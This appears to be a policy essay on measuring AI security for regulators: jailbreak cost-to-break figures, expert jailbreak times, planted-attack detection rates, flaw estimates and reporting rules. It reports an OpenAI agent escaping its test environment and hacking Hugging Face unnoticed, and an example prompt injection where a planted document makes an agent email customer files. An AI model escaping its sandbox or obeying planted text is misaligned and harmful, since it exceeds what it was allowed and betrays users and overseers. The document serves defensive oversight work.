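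In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain. Neither the random nor the expert search found a universal jailbreak for biological requests. The announcement goes further, describing $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the prices with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists the jailbreak techniques that a model should withstand, alone or combined. The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack using these techniques reliably gets the model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

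As with any fixed test, failing is more informative than passing. If a model fails, attackers can break it with methods that competitors already defend against, and its developer could have prevented this by using publicly described safeguards. A model that passes could still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, to techniques not on the list, or in other areas of harm. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

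FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks and defences change. Meeting the standard may take a while, since the strongest safeguards in the July test came from more than a year of work on several layers of defence.

### How long an expert needs

UK AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find one for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) said that the first model took about 10 minutes, with a public attack the team already knew, and the second took over seven hours, though the team had still broken every model it had tried.

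The time also varies within a single model. On one model, the experts needed about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributed the difference to developers' investment in protecting a few areas, and found that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. A provider that reports only its biological result may therefore be reporting its best one.

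More recently, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced these attacks and blocked them before release, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

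GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,000 to break according to the leaderboard, whereas six hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200, assuming a rate of $200 an hour. The figures may differ because AISI's experts can adapt their attacks, and because FAR.AI tested the released model, after OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses that AISI reported.

AISI may also have had more access than an ordinary customer. In joint testing of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and a view of its safety monitor's reasoning. By contrast, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and hours to break open-weight models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the Gleave interview. A developer may prefer to quote weeks and a critic hours, and both could be right about different attackers.

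Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and it is especially hard to compare across years. AISI's attackers have improved along with the safeguards, so a model that takes seven hours to break today may have much stronger safeguards than one that took seven hours in 2025. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours for the earlier model also concern different kinds of misuse, so the shorter time isn't evidence that safeguards got worse.

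OpenAI now describes a similar aim. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and that the company wants attackers to need considerable time and effort to find them. One part of its automated testing used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI added safeguards in response. Four private testing firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

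At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 200,000 hours would cost $400,000. That is the cost of the whole search, not the cost to break Astra, since the first jailbreak may have turned up at any point. It also leaves out the computing that the attacking models used. To estimate a cost to break, the regulator would need to know how much OpenAI had spent by the time it found each jailbreak.

### Robustness per unit of computing

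The dollar cost of an attack changes whenever a provider changes its fees. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead count the arithmetic operations an attack requires, including those of the judge and any model that helps the attacker. They point out that a model broken on the first attempt and a model broken on the tenth both have an attack success rate of 100% within ten attempts, although the second took about ten times as much effort to break.

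For each model and attack method, one study plots the share of successful attacks against the computing spent so far. It defines the cost to break as the amount of computing at which half of the attacks have succeeded, and treats that cost as infinite if fewer than half succeed within ten steps.

A cost to break should be based on the cheapest attack method that works. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. From the smallest to the largest, the cost of the most expensive method rose 20-fold, but the cost of the cheapest rose only 2.8-fold, and the cheapest method still succeeded 94% of the time on the largest model. A developer who reported only the 20-fold increase could claim a large improvement that would hardly affect an attacker using the cheapest method.

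Extra safety training also had mixed effects. On a version of Qwen3 with this training, the compute needed by the least demanding method rose slightly, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. But the most demanding method, which had never reached 50% success on the ordinary version, now did so. On the safety-trained version, the compute needed by the least demanding method varied about five-fold between kinds of harm. It was at the high end for harassment and the low end for cybercrime, so an average over all harms would have hidden the weakness on cybercrime, which probably matters more.

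These numbers can't be compared with the leaderboard's prices. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested small open-weight models and didn't use attacks adapted to particular defences. The amounts of computation are also tiny, since a modern AI chip can perform 25 trillion operations in about a second or less. When an attack needs so little computation, the attacker's time is probably the main expense, and a count of operations omits it. The method is more useful for comparing versions of a model than for deciding whether an attacker could afford to break one.

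### Planting attacks to measure detection

The regulator needs the detection rate for each kind of attempt to estimate how many attempts are missing from the provider's count of 1.2 million. The provider can measure these rates by staging attacks without telling the people who watch for them.

Suppose testers secretly carry out 20 hostile actions of one kind, such as logging in with stolen passwords, and the defenders notice six. The detection rate is 30%. If the defenders also confirmed 900 real attempts of that kind during the quarter, the estimated total is:

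real attempts = confirmed attempts / detection rate = 900 / 0.30 = 3,000

With only 20 planted actions, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 12% to 54%, so the real total could be anywhere from about 1,700 to 7,600. If the testers had planted 200 actions and the defenders had noticed 60, the range would narrow to roughly 2,400 to 3,800. Even the wide range shows that the defenders missed at least several hundred attempts.

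A provider can estimate how many intrusion attempts it faces by dividing the number it confirms by the share of planted test actions it notices. The count must exclude false alarms, since the division would scale them up too. The estimate also assumes that planted actions are as easy to notice as real ones, which is harder to ensure. If a provider faces 1,000 noisy attempts and notices 80% of them, and faces 2,000 quiet ones and notices 5%, it will confirm 800 noisy attempts and 100 quiet ones, or 900 in all. If the testers plant only noisy actions, the provider will estimate a total of 1,125. If they plant only quiet ones, it will estimate 18,000. To get the correct total of 3,000, it has to measure the detection rate for each kind and scale up each count separately.

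An AI provider can use the same approach for misuse of its models. Testers could open ordinary customer accounts and imitate a campaign to copy a model, while the staff who review alerts treat those accounts like any others. A few people outside that team should know about the test so they can step in before anyone calls the police. The provider should also remove the planted events from its published count.

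A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything detects every attack. Safeguards that refuse requests involve the same trade-off. In tests that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran for OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

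Steelwise's *The only SOC metric that matters, according to the NCSC* summarises a post by Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC about security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch for attacks. Chismon argues that only one measure shows whether a SOC is effective: "does it detect (and respond to) attacks in a timely manner?" Counting the alerts that analysts process encourages them to dismiss real attacks as false alarms, because closing an alert improves the figure.

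Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* adds that managers may still track such counts internally but shouldn't report them to outsiders. On that view, the provider should not have sent its regulator the 1.2 million figure. This seems too strict when the regulator also wants to follow what attackers are doing, but it is sound advice not to treat such counts as evidence of security.

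Attacks that get inside a well-defended organisation should be very rare, so a team can't learn its detection rate from real attacks alone. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* reports that Chismon recommends adding exercises. Secret red teaming is closer to a real attack. In "purple teaming", attackers and defenders work together openly, which lets them cover more routes but inflates the detection rate. The regulator should ask which kind of exercise produced any detection rate it receives.

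### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Testing can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A provider can apply the same method by having two teams test the same system independently and counting the flaws that both teams find.

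Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20 flaws, or a quarter. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 15 flaws are a quarter of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the teams found 30 different flaws, so about 30 of the estimated 60 remain undiscovered. The estimated total depends heavily on how many flaws both teams found. It would have been 100 with 3 flaws in common and about 38 with 8.

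The estimate is also usually too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it was. For example, a system might have 10 easy flaws that every team finds and 90 hard ones that each team has a 10% chance of finding. Each team will find about 19 flaws, with about 11 in common, so the estimated total will be about 33. The teams will have found about 27 between them, so the provider will think about six remain when about 73 do.

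FAR.AI's results suggest that different methods of attack tend to hit the same weak points. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A provider can reduce the problem by hiring teams with different skills, but if one team tests only the network and the other only the model, their findings will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

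The method suits software flaws better than jailbreaks. The FAR.AI toolkit alone can produce more than 100 million combinations, and two testers could disagree about whether two similar prompts are the same flaw. For software, the estimate is most useful as a warning. If it is high, there are probably at least that many flaws left, but a low estimate is weak evidence that few remain.

### Detection, containment and recovery times

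Of the measures in this section, only recovery times and repairs after a breach are evidence of resilience in the full sense. A high cost to break may keep most attackers out, and a high detection rate gives defenders a chance to respond, but neither measures how soon the company would recover.

Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* recommends that companies use red-team exercises to measure how long it takes to detect attackers, stop them from getting any further (containment) and remove them (eviction). Adobe's writer found these times more valuable than the number of flaws a red team discovers. A regulator should add the time until normal service returns, which a provider can measure by having its staff rebuild a copy of the service from backups.

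Recovery time depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI disrupted the July campaign to extract its models' reasoning 27 days after the first signs of it, but four days after the surge in activity. In an exercise, the testers record when they began, so the provider can measure from the first hostile action instead of the first alert.

Detection times should also account for attacks that nobody notices. Suppose a provider runs ten secret exercises. The defenders detect six of them, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 20 hours, and never detect the other four. The median of the six times is 4 hours. If the provider counts the missed attacks as taking longer than 20 hours, the median for all ten is 14 hours. Reporting only the 4-hour median would make the defenders look faster because it leaves out the attacks that were hardest to detect.

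Whether 14 hours is good enough depends on how fast the attacker works. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours, so a team that needs 14 hours to notice such an attack would notice it only after it had ended. Theft can be even faster, since an intruder with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy one terabyte of model weights in about two and a quarter hours. Recovery would not undo the theft, so for the weights the time to detection and containment matters far more than the time to restore the service.

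The victim of an attack sometimes notices it before the organisation it came from does. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gleave says Hugging Face noticed first because OpenAI had no internal monitoring that caught the agent. OpenAI has since begun monitoring all tool use by its Astra models inside the company and alerting staff who can stop the work. A secret exercise could have exposed the gap earlier if it had tested for attacks starting inside OpenAI as well as those from outside.

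Recovery times from real incidents are hard to compare because the incidents differ so much. NVISO's *Going beyond traditional metrics* (2021) points out that a complex case may take months to resolve properly, and that managers shouldn't punish a team for being thorough. A provider that expects criticism for slow recovery might declare an incident over before it has found everything the attacker left behind. Repeating the same exercise every year gives a fairer comparison, as long as the defenders don't learn to recognise it.

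The share of findings that the provider has fixed shows whether it learns from its tests. The regulator should ask for this share by severity and for the age of the oldest serious finding still open. It should count a repair only after someone has tested it. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI made several changes, but AISI could not check how well the final version resisted attack because of a configuration problem. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested known jailbreaks and found no material loss of protection. This is good evidence about the old attacks, but OpenAI's own searches also found new jailbreaks, so testers have to look for variants as well.

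The share also depends on which findings reach the provider. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Companies also disagree about what is worth fixing. Gleave recalls taking what FAR.AI considered a serious universal jailbreak to one developer, which replied that it wasn't on its roadmap. Another developer treated the same kind of result as its highest priority. A provider that leaves rejected reports out of its total can truthfully claim to have fixed every finding, so the regulator should ask to see those reports.

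## What rules ask for, and how to write a reporting requirement

A regulator who wants better security figures from AI companies can start with existing rules. Most require or suggest some kind of test, but few call for a number, and the company usually sets any threshold.

### The EU's rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use but don't have to give a figure for cybersecurity. The article lists attacks to guard against where appropriate, such as tampering with training data, but doesn't specify a test or a pass rate. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which could later include security.

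The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In June the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reported that members had approved amendments to simplify compliance. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu now gives the start date as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

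Article 9 of the same Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The provider would choose these itself, and could probably choose a 98% pass rate if it could show that this was appropriate for the system's purpose.

Providers may be able to meet such duties just by having the right documents. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A system that resisted 60% of attacks could get the same yes as one that resisted 98%. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 of the Act and in the Act's security rules for general-purpose models.

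The rules for general-purpose models may matter more to the invented provider, which sells access to a model. Article 55 has applied to the most capable of these models since August 2025. It requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to CSET, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply.

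The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code, requires each company to write a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out, which must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. To check that it meets the goal, the company carries out frequent red teaming, offers bug bounties, tests the integrity of its staff and installs intrusion-detection tools. It needs independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which the company is likely to judge for itself. The code sets no pass mark for these tests and doesn't require a count of intrusion attempts.

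The code is stricter about tests of a model's behaviour. The company must send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, all results relevant to serious risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. If the provider's 500 attacks were prompts relevant to such a risk, a company that had signed the code would have to explain how it ran and scored the tests behind the 98% figure. Five samples are too few to check a judge. If the judge were wrong about 2% of the responses, a sample of five would contain an error only about 10% of the time, so the AI Office should use its power to ask for more samples.

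Companies also have to update their reports when events undermine the case that a model is safe. The code's examples of such events include serious incidents and "near misses", which is the closest it comes to requiring companies to report failed attacks.

The code's drafters considered key performance indicators but left them out of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They strengthened the reporting commitments instead and warned readers not to expect indicators in the final version.

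### American rules

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but it comes closest to asking providers for penetration test pass rates and intrusion-attempt counts. Its measures, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, include red-teaming activities and the rate of anomalous events. NIST also suggests recording the conditions of each test with its results, and using red teaming to look for mismatches between claimed and actual performance. However, two organisations' counts would be hard to compare without a common definition of an anomalous event.

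NIST also recommends that organisations set their own minimum thresholds for deciding whether to deploy a system. The recommendation is in a passage of its generative AI guidance that the Secure Controls Framework includes in a comparison of security standards. According to NIST's *Manage*, the agency is revising the framework behind this advice and will then update the suggested actions, so the wording may change.

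*AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines AI red teaming as a third-party evaluation. Under that definition, 500 attacks by the provider's own staff wouldn't count as red teaming.

Two state laws focus on disclosure and incident reporting, and neither sets a pass rate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, including the role of any outside evaluators. They must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the law would not require reports of the 1.2 million stopped attempts, or even of most successful thefts. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due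 to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight the companies are to have: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

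The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract.

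The standards due in January are internal, and the published commitments don't include a common minimum. This could repeat the problem on the American power grid, where each operator wrote its own definition of an attempted intrusion. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the government's task force has also told AI companies to report incidents, which is different from reporting a count of attempts.

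| Rule | Test | Number | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | None specified for security | Accuracy only | "Appropriate" level |
| EU code, security measures | Red teaming, bug bounties, some outside reviews | None | Company sets its own security goal |
| EU code, model evaluations | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | All relevant results | Company sets and justifies its own |
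| NIST guidance (voluntary) | Red teaming | Event rates, response times and others | Organisation sets its own |
| California's SB 53 | Company describes its own assessments | None for security | Company describes its own |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Outside assessment of controls | None announced | Internal minimum standards |

### How financial supervisors test banks

Financial supervisors have more experience with simulated attacks. The Bank of England launched its CBEST scheme in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made such tests compulsory for many large financial firms. Firms that the authorities select must normally carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years.

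In these schemes, a few people at the bank form a control team and keep the test secret from the defenders. They agree with the supervisor which important functions the test will cover, such as payments. Specialists in threat intelligence then study who might attack the bank and how, and write scenarios based on real groups of attackers. A red team spends weeks (at least 12 under the EU's detailed rules) trying to carry out these scenarios on the bank's live systems.

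If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a login that a real attacker might eventually have stolen. The red team can then test how the bank copes with later stages of an attack, even if its outer defences held. A pass rate is therefore almost meaningless, since the testers may get past a defence because the bank let them through. Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the test together, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses.

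Under DORA, the supervisor receives a summary of the findings, the repair plan and documents showing that the bank followed the rules. It then issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly, which other EU authorities can accept instead of requiring the same test again. The attestation isn't a grade for the bank's security, and the European Central Bank says that TIBER-EU tests have no pass or fail. In Britain, the Bank of England publishes common weaknesses from CBEST tests without naming the firms.

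A bank that finds a serious flaw doesn't fail the test, so it has less reason to choose an easy one. But customers don't learn which banks did badly, and the scheme depends on supervisors having the skill and time to read long reports and press for repairs.

An AI regulator could use this approach for the servers that hold a company's weights, where a few realistic attempts by a skilled team are more informative than hundreds of scripted ones. It suits jailbreaks less well, because testers can run the same prompts on several companies' models and compare the results, so a regulator could reasonably set a pass mark for jailbreak tests or decide not to.

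### Whether to set a pass mark

Supporters of outcome-based regulation want the government to set the result and leave the method to companies, which know their systems better. This works only if the regulator has something to measure. Under a rule that requires "appropriate" cybersecurity, a company has little idea how much to spend, and the regulator has little basis for objecting until something has gone wrong.

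A common minimum can also identify the worst performers. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, for example, would separate the two leading models that its testers broke cheaply from the two they couldn't break, and no one would have to decide whether a 97% or a 98% pass rate was good enough.

Thresholds can also save regulators labour. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's security chapter expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but they still wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, because reports of this kind need skilled readers. A regulator with five technical staff may be able to enforce only a pass mark.

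The payment card industry has for years required many businesses that handle card data to have their internet-facing systems scanned every three months by an outside firm approved by the industry's standards body. The pass mark is the same for everyone. With some exceptions, a scan fails if it finds a flaw scored 4.0 or higher on a standard ten-point severity scale. But the scans look only for known flaws from the outside, and passing them, along with the industry's other checks, gives little assurance that a business is secure. The American retailer Target was certified under the wider standard in September 2013. About two months later, thieves began stealing the details of 40 million payment cards from its systems.

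Critics object that a target changes how companies test. Suppose a regulator accepts an attack success rate of up to 2% in a test of 500 attacks, and lets each company hire its own tester. A company whose true rate is 3% has about an 11% chance of passing a single test. If it commissions five independent tests and submits only the best result, its chance rises to about 46%. A company with a true rate of 1.5% that runs one test and reports the result has about a 14% chance of failing. The less secure company can therefore improve its chances without falsifying results or choosing an easy test.

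Some companies cheat on tests. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Independent researchers had helped uncover this by measuring emissions on the road. The case seems to be a better argument for tests that the company can't predict than against targets, though people often use it to argue against targets.

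The objection that counting findings penalizes the companies that test most thoroughly is harder to answer. Suppose two providers each have 20 serious flaws. One pays for a week of testing and finds 4, while the other pays for two months and finds 12. By a count of findings, the second looks three times worse, though it is much better placed to protect its customers. Real developers could also be penalized for better testing. Anthropic replaced a prompt injection benchmark because its models had nearly mastered it. If a law had required a score on the old benchmark, Anthropic would have had a reason to keep using it.

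Supporters could reply that these faults come from applying thresholds to tests the company controls. An outside body could choose the attacks, keep some secret, run them on every company's model and replace them regularly. The 12 flaws that the second provider found in its own testing would then affect its result only by helping it improve. Outside testing answers most of the objection for known attacks. It works less well for adaptive attacks, because the result depends on the attackers' skill, and a company could fail simply because it was assigned a better team.

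A regulator should therefore probably require a minimum level of resistance to known attacks, measured by a test that the company doesn't run itself. Failing would have consequences, but a company couldn't cite a pass as proof that its system was secure. For adaptive tests and penetration tests, the regulator can regulate the company's conduct, such as how often it tests and how soon it repairs a serious flaw. A pass mark for a figure the company produces itself, like the provider's 98%, would be the easiest rule to write but the worst of these options.

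### Independent testers and the right to publish

Conduct rules also depend on honest testing, and a tester who wants another contract has a reason to test gently. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, and that people wait before moving from an auditor to an audited company or the reverse. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, and companies to be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

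They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

A test can be independent even if the company being tested pays for it. Under DORA, banks pay for their own tests, but the authority approves the scope and follows the work. A bank may use its own testers under certain conditions, but every third test must use outside testers, and the threat intelligence must always come from outside the bank. The largest banks must always use outside testers. This seems a workable compromise for AI companies if the regulator has staff who can tell a hard test from an easy one.

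Under the EU code, companies should normally give outside evaluators at least 20 business days to evaluate a model and, where appropriate, a version of it with the fewest safeguards. Companies also agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who study released models and follow certain rules. A company's disclosure procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in cases such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

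Some delay in publication is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers. A permanent veto is harder to defend, because if a company can suppress bad reports, the published ones will make its security look better than it is, even if everything in them is true.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.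 All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements are a clear improvement on testing through the public website, and they show that deep access and independent publication are practical. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that supervisors place inside banks, although METR is there by agreement and not, like the examiners, by legal right. All four organisations are known mainly for studying how models behave, so a regulator shouldn't assume that their presence means anyone has tried to break into the servers that hold the weights.

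### A duty to report

A reporting requirement can prevent some of this gaming if it covers every test and not just the one the company prefers. The regulator could word it along these lines:

> The provider shall register each security test of a covered system with the regulator before the test begins. It shall report the result on the attached form within 30 days of the end of the test, even if it abandoned the test. It shall keep the prompts, responses, verdicts and logs for three years. The provider breaches this rule if it fails to report a test or, without good reason, leaves a serious finding unrepaired past the agreed date. A finding is not in itself a breach.

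Registering tests makes it harder for a company to commission five and submit only the best, since the regulator would know about the other four. The company could still try out attacks informally first, so the regulator would also need to limit what counts as preparation. The regulator shouldn't require registration of every small automated check, because the useful reports would be lost among thousands of others.

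The form itself can be short. The full version should go to the regulator and the company's board, with a public version that leaves out details of open weaknesses. For the invented provider's 98%, it might look like this:

| Simulated attacks | The provider's answer |
|---|---|
| Scope | Prompts to the public model and documents that its agent reads. Excluded: servers that hold the weights, staff accounts and suppliers' software |
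| Threat model | An outsider with an ordinary customer account and no inside knowledge |
| Tester and payer | An outside firm that the provider chose and paid. The firm may publish after 30 business days |
| System and date | The released model with all live filters, over three weeks early in the quarter |
| Unit and attempts | 50 goals, with 10 attempts at each |
| Recorded successes | Known attacks: 2 of 400 attempts, achieving 1 of 40 goals. Adapted attacks: 8 of 100 attempts, achieving 4 of 10 goals |
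| Judge error | People confirmed all 10 recorded successes. They also checked a random 100 of the 490 recorded failures and found 2 missed successes |
| Open findings | One serious finding, reported 40 days ago: a planted document can make the agent email a customer's files to a stranger |

The second half covers the 1.2 million:

| Intrusion attempts | The provider's answer |
|---|---|
| Definition of an attempt | One blocked network connection, one blocked prompt or one banned account |
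| Breakdown | 1,148,000 connections, 50,000 prompts and 2,000 accounts |
| Sensors | Firewalls on all internet-facing servers. A prompt filter on direct traffic, but not on traffic from one reseller |
| Changes since last quarter | A new prompt filter from the fifth week |
| False alarms | 120 of a random 200 blocked prompts were harmless |
| Estimated detection rate | The filter blocked 50 of 100 planted prompts. Not measured for connections or accounts |
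| Incidents | One: a stranger received a customer's files through the open finding above, 12 days after the testers reported it. Staff noticed after 30 hours |

The regulator can now see that the 98% doesn't measure how well the weights are protected from theft, because the test excluded the servers that hold them. The figure is probably also too high. If 2% of the attempts that the judge recorded as failures actually succeeded, there were about 10 more successes, or 20 in all, and the pass rate falls to 96%. The sample of 100 was small, so the true pass rate for this test could be anywhere from about 91% to 98%.

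The recorded pass rate by goal is 90%, but only 60% for adapted attacks. With only ten goals, the 95% confidence interval for the share an adaptive attacker would achieve runs from 12% to 74%. Even at the low end, an outsider with ten tries would achieve about one goal in eight, which is much more worrying than 2%.

About 96% of the intrusion attempts were blocked connections, and many of those were probably automated scans. Of the 50,000 blocked prompts, around 20,000 were real attempts at misuse. If the planted prompts were typical, the filter stopped half of all such attempts, so about 20,000 more got past it, though the model may have refused many of those. The reseller's traffic would add an unknown number. The regulator can't compare this quarter with the last until the provider recounts the old traffic with the new filter.

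With these answers, the regulator can ask for a separate test of the servers that hold the model's weights, a filter on the reseller's traffic and a date for the repair. It can also ask why the agent still had permission to email customers' files 12 days after the testers reported the weakness.
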